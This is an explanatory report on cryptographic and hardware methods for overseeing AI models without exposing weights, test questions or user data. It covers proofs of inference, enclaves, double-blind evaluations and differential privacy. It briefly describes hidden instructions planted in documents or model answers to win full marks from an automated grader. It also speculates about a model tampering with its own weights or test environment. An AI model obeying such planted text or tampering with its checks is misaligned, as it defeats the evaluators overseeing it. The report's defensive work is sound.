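If the developer had falsely claimed a total of 16, it would have had to start by sending a false formula, such as 5 + 6*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value for almost every *x* the regulator might pick. At *x* = 4 it gives 29 instead of 25, and the developer then has to defend that false number in the next round. In practice the regulator picks from an enormous range of numbers, so a developer that cheats has a negligible chance of escaping detection.

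This saves the regulator a great deal of work, because a sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only *n* rounds, or 30 for about a billion terms. In a real proof, the final calculation depends on the secret weights, so the regulator cannot do it itself. Instead, the developer opens its commitment at that one point and proves that the value is consistent with the committed weights.

The formulas that the developer sends reveal a little about the hidden numbers, so a zero-knowledge version has to disguise them with random values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast prover that omits this step, and estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the weights. The paper therefore recommends using the prover, as built, for models whose weights are already public.

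### The cost of proving an answer

Proofs of this kind were very slow to produce until recently. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM, from 2024, took over 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (its numerical weights) had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments). Checking a proof is much quicker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that a rerun of zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds to produce the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

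Two systems from 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, are far faster. Solberg describes FlashProve as concurrent work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also discusses FlashProve and gives a figure for an older system, ZKML. All the times in the table except ZKML's are for graphics processors (GPUs).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | A version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds, on 128 virtual processors | Yes |
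| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, on one A100 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens when proving 24 requests together, on one H100 | Yes |

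FlashProve is roughly 40 times faster per token than zkLLM, although it ran on a newer GPU. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a 4,096-token request on a model with tens of billions of parameters for about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. In April, Bicakci (2026) had still described proofs for models of that size as "computationally prohibitive" in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

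Proving a calculation still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it proves. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment spends reading the same prompt. Proving time per token also depends heavily on the set-up. Xia and colleagues list another prover, DeepProve, at up to 174 tokens per minute on the smallest GPT-2. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the same prover took 104 seconds for 16 tokens. Part of the difference is probably overhead that does not grow with the input, since going from 4 tokens to 32 made the proof take only about 1.8 times as long.

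Xia and colleagues explain that proofs take so long because AI chips do arithmetic on 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model itself.

### What a proof about an answer leaves out

A proof covers an exact calculation, but companies do not usually run their models exactly. Ordinary AI software rounds as it calculates, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so two honest runs of the same model can give different answers. Sable and FlashProve avoid this problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. If a company serves the original but proves things about the whole-number version, the proofs do not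 cover the model its customers use. Solberg addresses this by serving the whole-number version, which generates text at 79% of the speed of a comparable compressed model when handling 32 requests at once.

Song, an independent researcher, would leave the company's software alone. In FlashProve-Next, the developer commits to a record of the real calculation, and the proof then checks randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the calculation is wrong, checking *k* random pieces catches at least one error with probability

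1 − (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*.

If half the calculation were wrong, 20 checks would miss the problem about once in a million attempts. But a dishonest developer could keep generating new proofs until one passed, so Song checks 105 pieces from each of three groups. The default settings can still accept an answer when just under half of the calculation is wrong. They suit a regulator who worries that a company has swapped in a cheaper model, but would be poor at detecting small, targeted changes. The method is also slow. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, proving took about 103 times as long as generating the answer, and Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers.

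*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that reveals a small selection of the model's internal values and takes about 12 milliseconds to check. The method assumes that these values would look different if the developer had run something else, so its guarantee is statistical and weaker than zkLLM's.

A proof's value to an overseer depends on how much of an answer it covers as well as how strong it is. According to Solberg, FlashProve normally checks one token of an answer. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly, and would still accept an answer that had been cut short. Solberg is describing a competing system, but an overseer would need to ask how much any prover checks, how strictly, and whether it detects missing text.

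A proof that an answer came from the committed weights also does not show that the weights are any good. Song cites an attack by Gong, Liu and Li that uses a seemingly large model in which most of the weights contribute nothing useful, so the company can run it cheaply and still produce valid proofs. The regulator in the opening example is protected against this only because an auditor has already tested the committed model.

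### Proving how a model was trained

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system for answering questions about a model's history, such as whether the developer trained it on data it had promised to exclude. The developer first commits to its training data and the order in which it will use them, then proves that training on those data, from a random or public starting point, produced the weights. Later, an auditor can choose a calculation to run on the data or weights, such as counting the documents from a particular website. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it used the same data and weights as before. The auditor learns the answer and the model's general design, but nothing else about the data or weights.

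ZkAudit does not protect against tampering with the data before the developer commits to it. A proof about one training run also cannot show that the developer did not carry out another in secret.

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, it lasts a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and much of it is random. Researchers have therefore concentrated on fine-tuning, a relatively small adjustment to a finished model. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), proving one step of fine-tuning on a single example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the data took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At 249 seconds each, proving a thousand steps would take almost three days,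 and training a large model from scratch requires far more computation than that.

It takes less computation to prove something about the finished model. The system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model achieves the score its developer claims on inputs that an auditor chooses. In tests on synthetic inputs, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with slightly over a billion parameters and, according to Xia and colleagues, 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. But the proof contains no information about how the developer achieved the score, so an auditor could not use it to determine whether the developer had used forbidden data.

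### Secure multi-party computation

A developer can produce a zero-knowledge proof only about data it holds. Some questions, such as how many safety incidents several developers had in total, depend on confidential data from each of them. **Secure multi-party computation** lets the developers calculate the answer without sharing their individual numbers, as theorems by Yao and by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson show.

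Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. They agree to work modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any result. Each developer splits its number into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its number. A, for instance, uses 61, 88 and 55, which add up to 204, or 4 modulo 100. Each developer keeps one share and sends a different one to each of the others.

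| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 61 | 88 | 55 | 4 |
| B's incidents | 12 | 40 | 55 | 7 |
| C's incidents | 33 | 91 | 78 | 2 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 6 | 19 | 88 | 13 |

Each developer then adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. A announces 6, B announces 19 and C announces 88. These add up to 113, or 13 modulo 100, which is the correct number of incidents.

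B has received 88 from A, but A's number could still be anything from 0 to 99, depending on the two shares B has not seen. Someone who knew two of A's three shares could not narrow that range either. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because a total of 113 incidents would also have appeared as 13.

The result reveals more, because each developer can subtract its own number from 13 and learn the sum of the other two. A, for example, learns that B and C had 9 incidents between them. If A and B shared their numbers with each other, they could work out C's exactly. The developers could reduce this leak by sending their totals privately to a regulator instead of announcing them. The regulator would learn that there were 13 incidents, and the developers would learn nothing unless it published the figure.

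Like the lying millionaire, C could enter a false number, and the calculation would not reveal it. C could also enter the right number but then announce 86 instead of 88, which would reduce the result to 11. The developers can guard against a false announcement by committing to their shares and proving that they added them correctly.

Addition is easy because each developer can add its own shares without consulting the others, so counting incidents adds almost no overhead. Multiplication is harder because every share of one secret number must be multiplied by every share of the other, and different developers hold those shares, so they have to exchange messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead of running language models this way to communication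 between the parties. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the total overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, a range taken from earlier work. An answer that normally takes one second would then take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours.

Multi-party computation also provides flow governance, because as long as a secret exists only as shares, no shareholder can use it without the others' cooperation. Trask and colleagues suggest choosing shareholders for this purpose, so that a company, a regulator and a consumer group, for example, could each hold a share and therefore a veto. This protects the secret only if the shareholders do not conspire, so it matters that they have different interests.

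### Homomorphic encryption

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a company perform calculations on data it would normally have to decrypt first. One party encrypts the data, another performs the calculation on the encrypted version, and the first party decrypts the result.

A simple form of computing on encrypted data works for addition. Suppose a developer wants an outside firm to add 4 and 7 without learning either number. Working modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any result, the developer adds a secret number to each, say 50 and 31, and sends the firm 54 and 38. The firm returns their sum, 92. The developer subtracts the sum of the secret numbers, 81, and gets 11. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much more complicated mathematics to allow multiplication as well, and the two operations together are enough for any calculation a computer can do.

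With such a scheme, an evaluator could encrypt its test questions and send them to a developer. The developer would run its model on the encrypted questions and return encrypted answers, which only the evaluator could read. The developer would not see the questions, and the model's weights would never leave the developer's servers.

Homomorphic encryption requires far fewer messages between the parties than multi-party computation, but Trask and colleagues note that even fairly simple tasks need heavy computation. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of both techniques at two to four orders of magnitude. Bicakci considers homomorphic encryption impractical for today's language models and suggests using it or multi-party computation only for small, sensitive steps such as adding up scores.

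Encryption also does not show which calculation the developer performed. The developer could run the encrypted questions through a safer model than the one it sells, and the evaluator would see only good answers. To rule this out, the evaluator would need a proof that the developer used the right model, which would add computation to a method that already requires too much.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

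A **secure enclave** is a part of a computer designed so that even the operator who owns the machine cannot read its contents. It protects data with hardware rather than relying on mathematics alone. Through **remote attestation**, the hardware produces a signed report that people elsewhere can use to check which software the enclave is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how these parts fit together.

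1. *The hardware key.* The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so that anyone can recognise the signature of a genuine chip.
2. *Encrypted memory.* Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
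3. *Measured software.* As each layer of software loads, from the lowest level up to the application, the system computes its fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprints, and these form the core of the attestation report.
4. *Reproducible builds.* A fingerprint is not much use to people who do not know which program it belongs to. The software's authors therefore publish their source code in a form that produces an identical program every time. Anyone can build the program, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the report.
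5. *Checks before anyone sends data.* Each party makes sure that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the fingerprints match the software it expects, and that the report is new. To test whether it is new, the party sends a random number that the report has to include. If everything matches, the party sends its data through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open.

Two parties can use an enclave to do what multi-party computation does, with much less overhead. Trask, Messing and colleagues use Yao's two millionaires as their example. One millionaire starts an enclave with a simple public program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the enclave's report before sending in their bank balances.

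The protection depends on the software inside. If the program allowed an administrator to log in remotely, a genuine report would not stop the administrator from changing the program afterwards. A program could also copy the data and send it elsewhere. The parties therefore need to inspect the code, or rely on someone who has. Manufacturers keep the chip's lowest-level software secret, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for that part. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, a cloud company would have to conspire with the chip manufacturer to defeat the protection. This assumes that the hardware has no flaws that would let the cloud company do it alone.

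An enclave also protects only what happens inside it. Forough and colleagues warn that an AI agent may run in an enclave while its memory, search tools or other services run outside. A regulator who checked the enclave's report would learn nothing from it about those parts.

Bicakci applies the technique to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring instructions secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but rejected applicants want to know that it judged them by the declared rules. Bicakci proposes that an enclave produce a signed record for each application, containing the result and fingerprints of the application, the model and the scoring instructions. An appeal board could then confirm that the agency had used the right model and had not altered the application or the score. The record would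 not show that the score was fair, and Bicakci says the agency would still need bias studies and human reviewers.

### The cost of enclaves

Enclaves add little overhead because the GPU does its calculations at normal speed. The extra work comes mainly from encrypting data as they move between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises earlier research that identified transfers between the main processor and the GPU as an important source of delay. The overhead therefore matters less when the GPU has more to do between transfers. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this pattern on NVIDIA's H200 chip, where the slowdown shrank as the inputs grew longer and the machine handled more of them at once.

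Cai and colleagues (2025), whose results Song cites, measured the same effect on the older H100. The enclave reduced the machine's throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. NVIDIA's figure for the H100, which Trask, Messing and colleagues quote, is less than 5%.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs with and without protection on a single machine with newer B200 chips. It reports a performance loss of about 1% to 3% with suitable settings, but 30% to 40% with standard software as supplied. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies have an interest in low figures. Even a 40% loss is tiny compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

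An overseer that trusts the chip manufacturer therefore has little reason to require a proof of every answer. An overseer that doesn't trust the manufacturer could require proofs only for a small sample of answers or for the few that matter most. Whichever technique it uses, the overseer may still infer private data from the results, as the developers did with the total of 13. Preventing that requires output privacy, which usually means adding noise to the results, as in differential privacy.

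| Technique | Properties it supplies | What the parties have to trust | Cost on AI workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and signatures | Input verification: who supplied the data, and whether anyone has changed them since | The signer, to have told the truth | Milliseconds for a simple commitment; several minutes for those in *VeriLoRA* |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Output verification, and input verification for facts that someone can calculate from committed data; the checker does not see the data | The mathematics, the proof software and the source of the committed data | About 40 to 90 times the ordinary calculation for the fastest 2026 systems; about 1,000 times for a step of fine-tuning |
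| Secure multi-party computation | Input privacy and flow governance | Enough of the parties not to conspire, and all of them to enter true data | Very little for a sum; about 100 to 10,000 times the ordinary calculation for a language model |
| Homomorphic encryption | Input privacy | The holder of the key, and the party doing the calculation to run the right program | About 100 to 10,000 times the ordinary calculation |
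| Secure enclaves with remote attestation | Input privacy and output verification | The chip manufacturer, the hardware and the software inside the enclave | About 1% to 15% extra in most measurements; 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings |

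## Can a secret model be tested with secret questions?

A **double-blind evaluation** is a test in which the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model weights. An ordinary test exposes one or the other. If the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's API, the developer can read them and could train its next model on them. If the developer hands over the weights, the questions stay secret but the weights may leak.

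Developers rarely take the second risk, giving an evaluator their model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a developer may have reason to keep the weights even from some of its own staff. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who report the main trial so far in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has been given a leading model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its questions secret. Evaluators therefore usually send the developer their questions and rely on a contract, often with a "zero-logging" arrangement under which the developer does not store them.

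### What leaked questions do to a score

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaks by training dozens of language models on data that deliberately included different numbers of copies of MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. The paper also estimated how much error in predicting the test's text would remain however much computing power went into training. This error was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316, so the models trained on 316 copies had probably memorised most of the text.

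Leaks also happen by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

This evidence supports only part of the case for double-blind evaluation. An evaluator's question that leaked from a server log into the training data might appear there once or twice, far short of 100 copies. But a developer that wanted to cheat could repeat it any number of times. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite no case in which questions sent through an API ended up in training. Google's announcement of the trial, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that contracts and zero-logging have long kept such questions confidential.

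The stronger argument is that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept its promise. A developer that has never looked at the questions cannot prove it, so a good score remains open to doubt. Honest developers therefore also have a reason to want a double-blind test.

Governments have started to commission tests that no model has seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre for testing AI. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do better on those questions than on new ones. Fenkell was promoting his company's product, but the problem is real, and it recurs once an evaluator has to send its new questions to a developer.

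### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined tried a double-blind evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. Each organisation set up a server that held its private files and offered the other side a *mock* version, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write and debug an evaluation program using the mocks, then submit it with rules about which files it could use and who would receive the results. Both organisations reviewed the program and signed it. The real files then travelled through encrypted channels to a secure enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip. The enclave ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

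The test used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret questions. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture (the design of its layers), which a developer would probably want to hide in a real test.

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the program took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The other 96% or so was spent on people reaching agreement. The participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock icon web browsers use to show a secure connection.

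The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out. Because it used only five rows of public data, it could not show whether either would trust the system with something valuable. Beers and Toner, in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*, count it among several demonstrations that have brought routine outside scrutiny "within reach", which seems to overstate what such a limited test showed.

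### The 2026 protocol

Google announced the first trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

The first evaluator, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the test has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for official use. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The second evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

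An enclave alone does not make such a test double-blind. Yao's two millionaires can both read the program that compares their fortunes, but a developer and an evaluator may each need to run code that the other must not read. The developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's code can reveal how the answers are marked. If neither can read the other's code, neither knows whether that code will copy their data out of the enclave.

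Trask, Messing and colleagues address this with redaction. Programs are built from smaller functions, and the smallest, such as adding two tables of numbers, are not secret. The parties draw up an **allow-list** of functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. A developer can then black out the sensitive parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on the list. This shows that the hidden code cannot send the evaluator's questions anywhere, without revealing how the model works.

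The full protocol has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and code, the evaluator gathers its questions and code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed report of its software and check it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this.
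5. Both upload their private files and their code, with redactions if they want them.
6. Each reads the other's code, along with confirmation that the redacted parts use only listed functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose when they submitted the code.

In the paper's diagram of this process, only aggregate figures leave the enclave. AVERI received more, because its staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could still see neither the prompts nor the answers. But an evaluator that reads every answer learns as much about the model's behaviour as it would through an API. That matters little if the model is already on sale, but more if it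 is unreleased and might explain how to make a weapon.

### Whom the evaluators had to trust

Google announced, without qualification, that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The paper's claims are more careful, and its section on future work lists several gaps.

The most important limitation is that the allow-list did not cover all of the code. Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code was neither covered by the allow-list nor open to inspection by the evaluators. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. For that code, AVERI lacked the guarantee that redaction was meant to provide and had to rely on Google's good faith and on whatever limits the rest of the enclave's software placed on outgoing messages.

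The evaluators also could not fully check the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes the system's source code and the fingerprints of genuine copies, and outsiders have validated the process that derives the fingerprints from the code. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system and confirm that it matches. Google's own services also signed and verified the report that the evaluators used to identify the running software.

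These gaps would matter less if the enclave had run on a neutral company's computers. The protection depends on the cloud company having no reason to conspire with the chip manufacturer. In this trial, the cloud company was Google, which had also developed the model being tested and was the party the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. The weights never had to leave Google's cloud, so the trial is little evidence of whether a developer would send them to an enclave elsewhere. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side, but it had no real secrets to protect.

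None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. Reading them would have been much harder, and more deliberate, with the enclave than with an API. The enclave also removed the risk that a routine log would end up in the training data. The trial protects well against accidents but less well against a determined developer.

Outsiders can't learn much about Gemini's safety from the trial. Neither the paper nor the announcements by Google and OpenMined give a score, and the paper omits the number of prompts the evaluators used. It also relies on NVIDIA's figure for the enclave's overhead and contains no measurement of its own.

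The paper's 30 authors all work for organisations that took part. Fifteen list Google as an employer, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined, the maker of the software. Four are from AVERI, two from MLCommons and one from Singapore's institute. OpenMined's post names Google among its early funders. The authors deserve credit for publishing the gaps, but no independent team has yet reported how well the protection worked.

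The paper, like the 2024 pilot, reports that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. Computing overhead was no longer the main bottleneck. Standard contracts and reusable, already reviewed software would presumably shorten both tasks. Redaction could lengthen them, because somebody has to decide which functions belong on the list.

### Attestable Audits and medical tests

A year earlier, an academic team had built a similar system, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). It loads a model and a test into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The hidden test code runs in a sandbox, a sealed area within the enclave, so that it cannot interfere with the rest of the system. The enclave releases only one aggregate result. It signs a statement linking that result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log. Customers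 could later check that the model answering them is the one with that score.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on public tests, so, like the 2024 pilot, it protected nothing secret. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model got 51.4% right in the enclave and 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. Most of the gap seems to come from compressing the model to fit the enclave's memory, since the same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two similar machines without an enclave. An overseer would still need to be wary of treating a compressed model's score as the original's.

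Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the GPU. A 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Schnabl and colleagues reported that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and later measurements on such chips are far lower still.

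The public log addresses a kind of cheating that secret questions cannot prevent. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the best result. Suppose 27 versions would each give a harmful answer to 5% of all possible prompts, and an evaluator tests each on a different random set of 500. The standard error of each score is

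√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.01, or one percentage point.

The best of 27 such scores will typically be about two standard errors better than average, so the developer could advertise a rate of about 3% without having made the model any safer. In the 2026 protocol, the evaluator must approve every run and so knows how many there were, but the public learns the number only if the evaluator discloses it. A log of every run would let anyone count them.

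Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which report to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one machine could expose the model and the questions.

A similar problem arises in medicine, where the test data are patients' records. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, that runs in protected hardware. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), this version lets people test models on real clinical data without exposing the data or the model's code. Hospitals have a stronger reason than most evaluators to keep their test data secret, since they cannot replace a leaked patient record with a new one.

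| Trial | Model | Test data | Whose cloud | Were both sides' assets really secret? | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute (2024) | GPT-2 | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Microsoft's | No | None |
| *Attestable Audits* (2025) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 500 prompts from each of three public tests | Amazon's | No | Yes |
| Google and AVERI (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reserve prompts from AILuminate | Google's | Yes | None in the paper |
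| Google and Singapore's institute (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The institute's own prompts | Google's | Yes | None in the paper |

### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on a machine with a single H100. Trask, Messing and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of protected chips, which they describe as the next milestone. The chips in a cluster constantly exchange data, which the system has to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead from this encryption grows with the share of time the chips spend exchanging data. The other main source of overhead shrinks when the machine handles many requests at once. This suits a fixed test with thousands of prompts, which the evaluator can submit in large batches.

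Security may be a greater obstacle than speed. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model even if nobody can read the messages. They call for research on this before anyone uses large clusters.

### Which tests fit

Double-blind evaluation works best when the evaluator can write the questions and the marking rules in advance. Multiple-choice tests are the easiest, because a short program can compare the model's choices with the right answers and output a percentage. Other tests need judgement, such as deciding whether a reply to someone planning a crime is harmful. AILuminate normally uses a group of specially trained models for this. The evaluator can load such models into the enclave, which requires more memory, or take the answers out of the enclave and read them, as AVERI did.

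Automatic marking would reveal less, but it could be fooled. Bicakci, whose design uses a language model to help score grant applications, worries that applicants will hide instructions to award full marks, for example in white text. A tested model's answers could contain similar instructions, and nobody would notice if the enclave released only an average score. Bicakci would screen each document first and record anything suspicious, and an evaluator could do the same with answers.

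Some evaluators want to study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They could submit a program that does this, and the 2024 pilot placed no restrictions on what an evaluation program could contain. But the developer would have to review the program carefully, because a program that can read the weights could copy them into its results. Limiting the result to a single score would largely prevent this. To write the program, the evaluator would also need to know something about the model's architecture, which the developer may want to hide.

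Tests that change as they go along are harder to run this way. An expert trying to talk a model out of its safety rules, for example, chooses each message after reading the last reply. Such a test could work if both sides had approved a program that accepts new messages, but any change to the program would need another round of review. Open-ended investigations are harder still, because evaluators find out what they need to see only during the investigation.

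AI agents pose a different problem, because many tests of their abilities require websites or other outside services, and an enclave restricts outside connections to protect its contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could still help test hacking ability. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the system, as they describe it, fingerprints software as it loads, so it would need another check to detect later changes.

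Secret questions also prevent the developer from checking whether a bad score was deserved. AILuminate's public half helps a little, since developers can study 12,000 prompts of the same general kind. An evaluator could also publish a fingerprint of its secret questions before the test, so that an arbitrator could later confirm which questions it used and judge whether they were fair. The enclave's signed report cannot establish fairness, because a badly designed test would produce an equally valid report.

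## Can AI use be studied without exposing the people who use it?

A test like the one on Gemini shows how a model answers an evaluator's questions, but not what people ask it in daily life or how often someone uses it to plan a fraud. The evidence for that is in users' conversations, which can contain medical histories, business plans and confessions. Anthropic published a system in 2024 for studying conversations in bulk without anyone reading them, and Google has since built one with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Both work fairly well for learning what large numbers of people do, but are not much use for finding a single dangerous user while their privacy protections are on.

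### How harmless totals leak

Suppose a developer publishes a weekly count of the people in a small town who have asked its chatbot about bankruptcy. One week the count is 41. A shopkeeper then closes his account, and the next count is 40. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows he closed his account can infer that he asked about bankruptcy. Neither count identifies him alone, but comparing them does, just as comparing two averages revealed the absent student's age.

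Withholding small numbers does not always conceal them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. Even if the developer withholds the figure for high frustration, a reader can work out that it was one conversation. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

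An attacker can also combine totals like simultaneous equations. Suppose the totals show that exactly one of Ann and Ben has asked about depression, exactly one of Ben and Cat has, and both Ann and Cat have. The attacker then knows that Ann and Cat asked and Ben did not.

Blurring the figures slightly is not enough to prevent this, because "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy", as a textbook by Dwork and Roth puts it (quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*). Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, modelled a database as a column of *n* ones and zeros, one for each person, and let an attacker ask for the total over any group of people. They proved that if the errors in the answers are much smaller than √*n*, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the entire column. For 10,000 people,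 √*n* is 100, so if every answer were within a few of the true total, an attacker could eventually work out nearly everyone's value.

### Differential privacy

A developer therefore has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones. **Differential privacy**, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy is lost. Publishers usually meet this limit by adding random noise.

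Take two data sets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, *e*^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. An attacker who started out 50% sure that someone's conversation was in the data could end up at most 62% sure. A looser version of the definition adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

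This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it covers only what the attacker can learn from a person's own record. If a study finds that most law students use chatbots for their coursework, people may suspect a particular law student of doing so whether or not her conversations were in the data.

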